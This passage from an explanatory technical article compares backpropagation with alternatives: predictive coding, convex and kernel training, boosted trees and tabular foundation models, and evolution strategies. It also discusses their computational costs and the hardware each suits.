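Forward-only training comes closer to backpropagation on smaller images. In *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026), a 17-layer network reached 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.2% for the nine-layer network that Das and colleagues trained with a tuned SGD recipe. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the forward-only network reached 49.9%, compared with 61.8% for backpropagation.

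Predictive coding is a local method that began as a theory of the brain. Training fixes the first layer to the input and the last layer to the target, then lets the values x in between settle so as to minimise

E = ½ · Σ |xₗ − Wₗ·xₗ₋₁|², summed over the layers l

Each layer then adjusts its weights to reduce its own term. Supporters of the method argue that it disturbs existing knowledge less than backpropagation does. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) illustrates this with a network that has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, with all weights equal to 1. For an input of 1, both outputs are 1. Suppose the targets are −1 and 1, so only the first output is wrong.

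Both outputs share the hidden unit's weight, so a small step of backpropagation moves the correct output half as far as the wrong one. In predictive coding, the hidden value first settles at 1/3, and changing the weights then moves the correct output 0.4 times as far as the wrong one. With suitable learning rates for the two layers, the correct output does not move at all. Oliviers and colleagues prove that the benefit is greatest in deep, narrow linear networks, and they find similar effects in small non-linear ones.

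Even if predictive coding learns more from each example, it may not learn more for the same computation, because the network's values have to settle again for every example or mini-batch. The method has also not reached the scale of modern models. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports stable training of fully connected networks with more than 100 layers and skip connections, but only on simple classification tasks. It leaves open whether predictive coding can train a standard transformer.

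### What convex training costs

Convex training would remove the dependence on starting weights that the critics complained about. The obstacle is its cost as the data grow.

A kernel method compares training examples in pairs, so n examples have n² kernel values. Solving for the weights αᵢ exactly can take on the order of n³ operations. With a million examples, the table of kernel values has 10¹² entries and needs about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. With ten times as many examples, the method would need 100 times the storage and up to 1,000 times the computation, while one SGD step would take the same computation as before.

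Practical programs compute many kernel values only when needed. Others replace the kernel with a few thousand random features, which makes the amount of computation roughly proportional to n, but the method still does not learn its features.

Pilanci and Ergen proved in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020) that one can train a two-layer ReLU network, including its hidden units, by solving an exactly equivalent convex problem.

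The two-weight network illustrates the first step. If v stands for the product w1·w2, the network's loss becomes (v − 1)²/2, which is convex. For a given v, the smallest possible value of w1² + w2² is 2|v|, so a penalty of β(w1² + w2²)/2 becomes β|v|, which is also convex.

ReLU units add a complication, because each unit is active for some examples and not for others. If one fixes the set of examples for which a unit is active, its output is linear in its incoming weights, which can merge with its outgoing weight in the same way. Pilanci and Ergen therefore list every possible pattern p of active examples and solve

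minimise ½ · |Σ Dₚ·X·(vₚ − uₚ) − y|² + β · Σ (|vₚ| + |uₚ|), summed over the patterns p

The rows of X are the inputs, y contains the targets, and Dₚ sets the rows of inactive examples to zero. The vector vₚ represents units with a positive outgoing weight, and uₚ represents units with a negative one. Linear constraints ensure that each vector produces its pattern. If the network has enough hidden units, this problem has the same minimum value as the network's loss with the usual penalty on large weights.

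The difficulty is the number of patterns. For n examples with r inputs each, in general position, it is

2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n − 1. With 1,000 examples, there are 2,000 patterns for two inputs, about a million for three, and about 5 × 10²¹ for ten. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 inputs. One can use a random sample of the patterns instead, but then the problem is no longer guaranteed to be equivalent to training the network. The result settles a question of principle, since a non-convex network can have an exact convex form, but for inputs of realistic size that form is far too large to solve.

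### Tables of data

For most of the past two decades, gradient-boosted decision trees were usually the strongest method for tables such as medical records or bank transactions, ahead of neural networks. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Although the method has "gradient" in its name, it does not use backpropagation.

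Studies comparing trees with networks disagreed, partly because some used only 5 or 11 datasets. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner. It ran every model with its default settings, so the result doesn't show how the methods compare when tuned.

A new kind of network, the tabular foundation model, has since outperformed boosted trees. These models are trained once on a very large number of artificial tables. For a new table, they take the labelled rows as input and predict the missing labels in a single forward pass, without further training. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of these models now rank well ahead of tuned and combined boosted trees on two broad benchmarks, TabArena and BeyondArena. The paper's largest model, with 214 million weights, ranks first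 on both.

This result counts in favour of gradient training, because Kumo Tabular is trained with Muon and AdamW, which are gradient-based optimizers. But tree ensembles also help produce its training data. Random tree ensembles generate some of the relationships in the artificial tables, and a small tree ensemble filters out tables whose labels are too hard to predict.

Which method requires less computation from a user depends on whether someone else has already trained a model they can use. Each version of the largest model took about 11,600 GPU-hours to train, which only makes sense because many users can share the result. Someone with a single table and no access to such a model can still train boosted trees with little computation, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary network would often do no better.

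### How much is due to hardware and decades of tuning

Some of backpropagation's lead comes from engineering. EGGROLL's hundredfold speed-up came from adapting the basic idea of evolution strategies to existing processors, which nobody had done in the decades since those strategies began. Liu, Lang and colleagues add that standard training software is designed for backpropagation and wastes some of the advantages of zeroth-order methods. One such advantage is that processors sharing the work need to exchange only one number per trial, because each can regenerate the noise from its random seed.

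Tuning can also change how well a method seems to work. In Qin and Huang's experiment, training the layers below the output layer with forward gradients at first gave a perplexity of 1,733, much worse than leaving those layers at their random starting weights. Lowering the learning rate for these noisy gradients reduced the perplexity to 387. Backpropagation needed similar discoveries, such as the right scale for the starting weights, but researchers have had much longer to make them.

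Engineering cannot remove the d/N error, however, because it comes from measuring one number per trial. In the calculation for fine-tuning, evolution strategies need about 2r/3 times as much computation as backpropagation, where r is the number of directions in which the loss curves. A chip that made forward passes 1,000 times cheaper would therefore let evolution strategies match backpropagation only if r were below about 1,500. It may be that small for some fine-tuning tasks, but the results on training from scratch suggest that it is larger there.

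Local learning rules are harder to judge because we have no comparable formula for their limits. They fall further behind backpropagation on harder image tasks, which could be because the rules are fundamentally weaker or because researchers have not put enough effort into them at that scale.

The case for alternatives is strongest on hardware that cannot easily run backpropagation. Optical and analog chips can run a network's forward pass with very little energy. According to Qin and Huang, a backward pass through such a chip requires either sending signals through it in reverse and measuring them inside the device, or having an accurate digital copy of the chip. Random trials only require running the chip forward and measuring its output, so they could be the better choice there even if they need many more runs.
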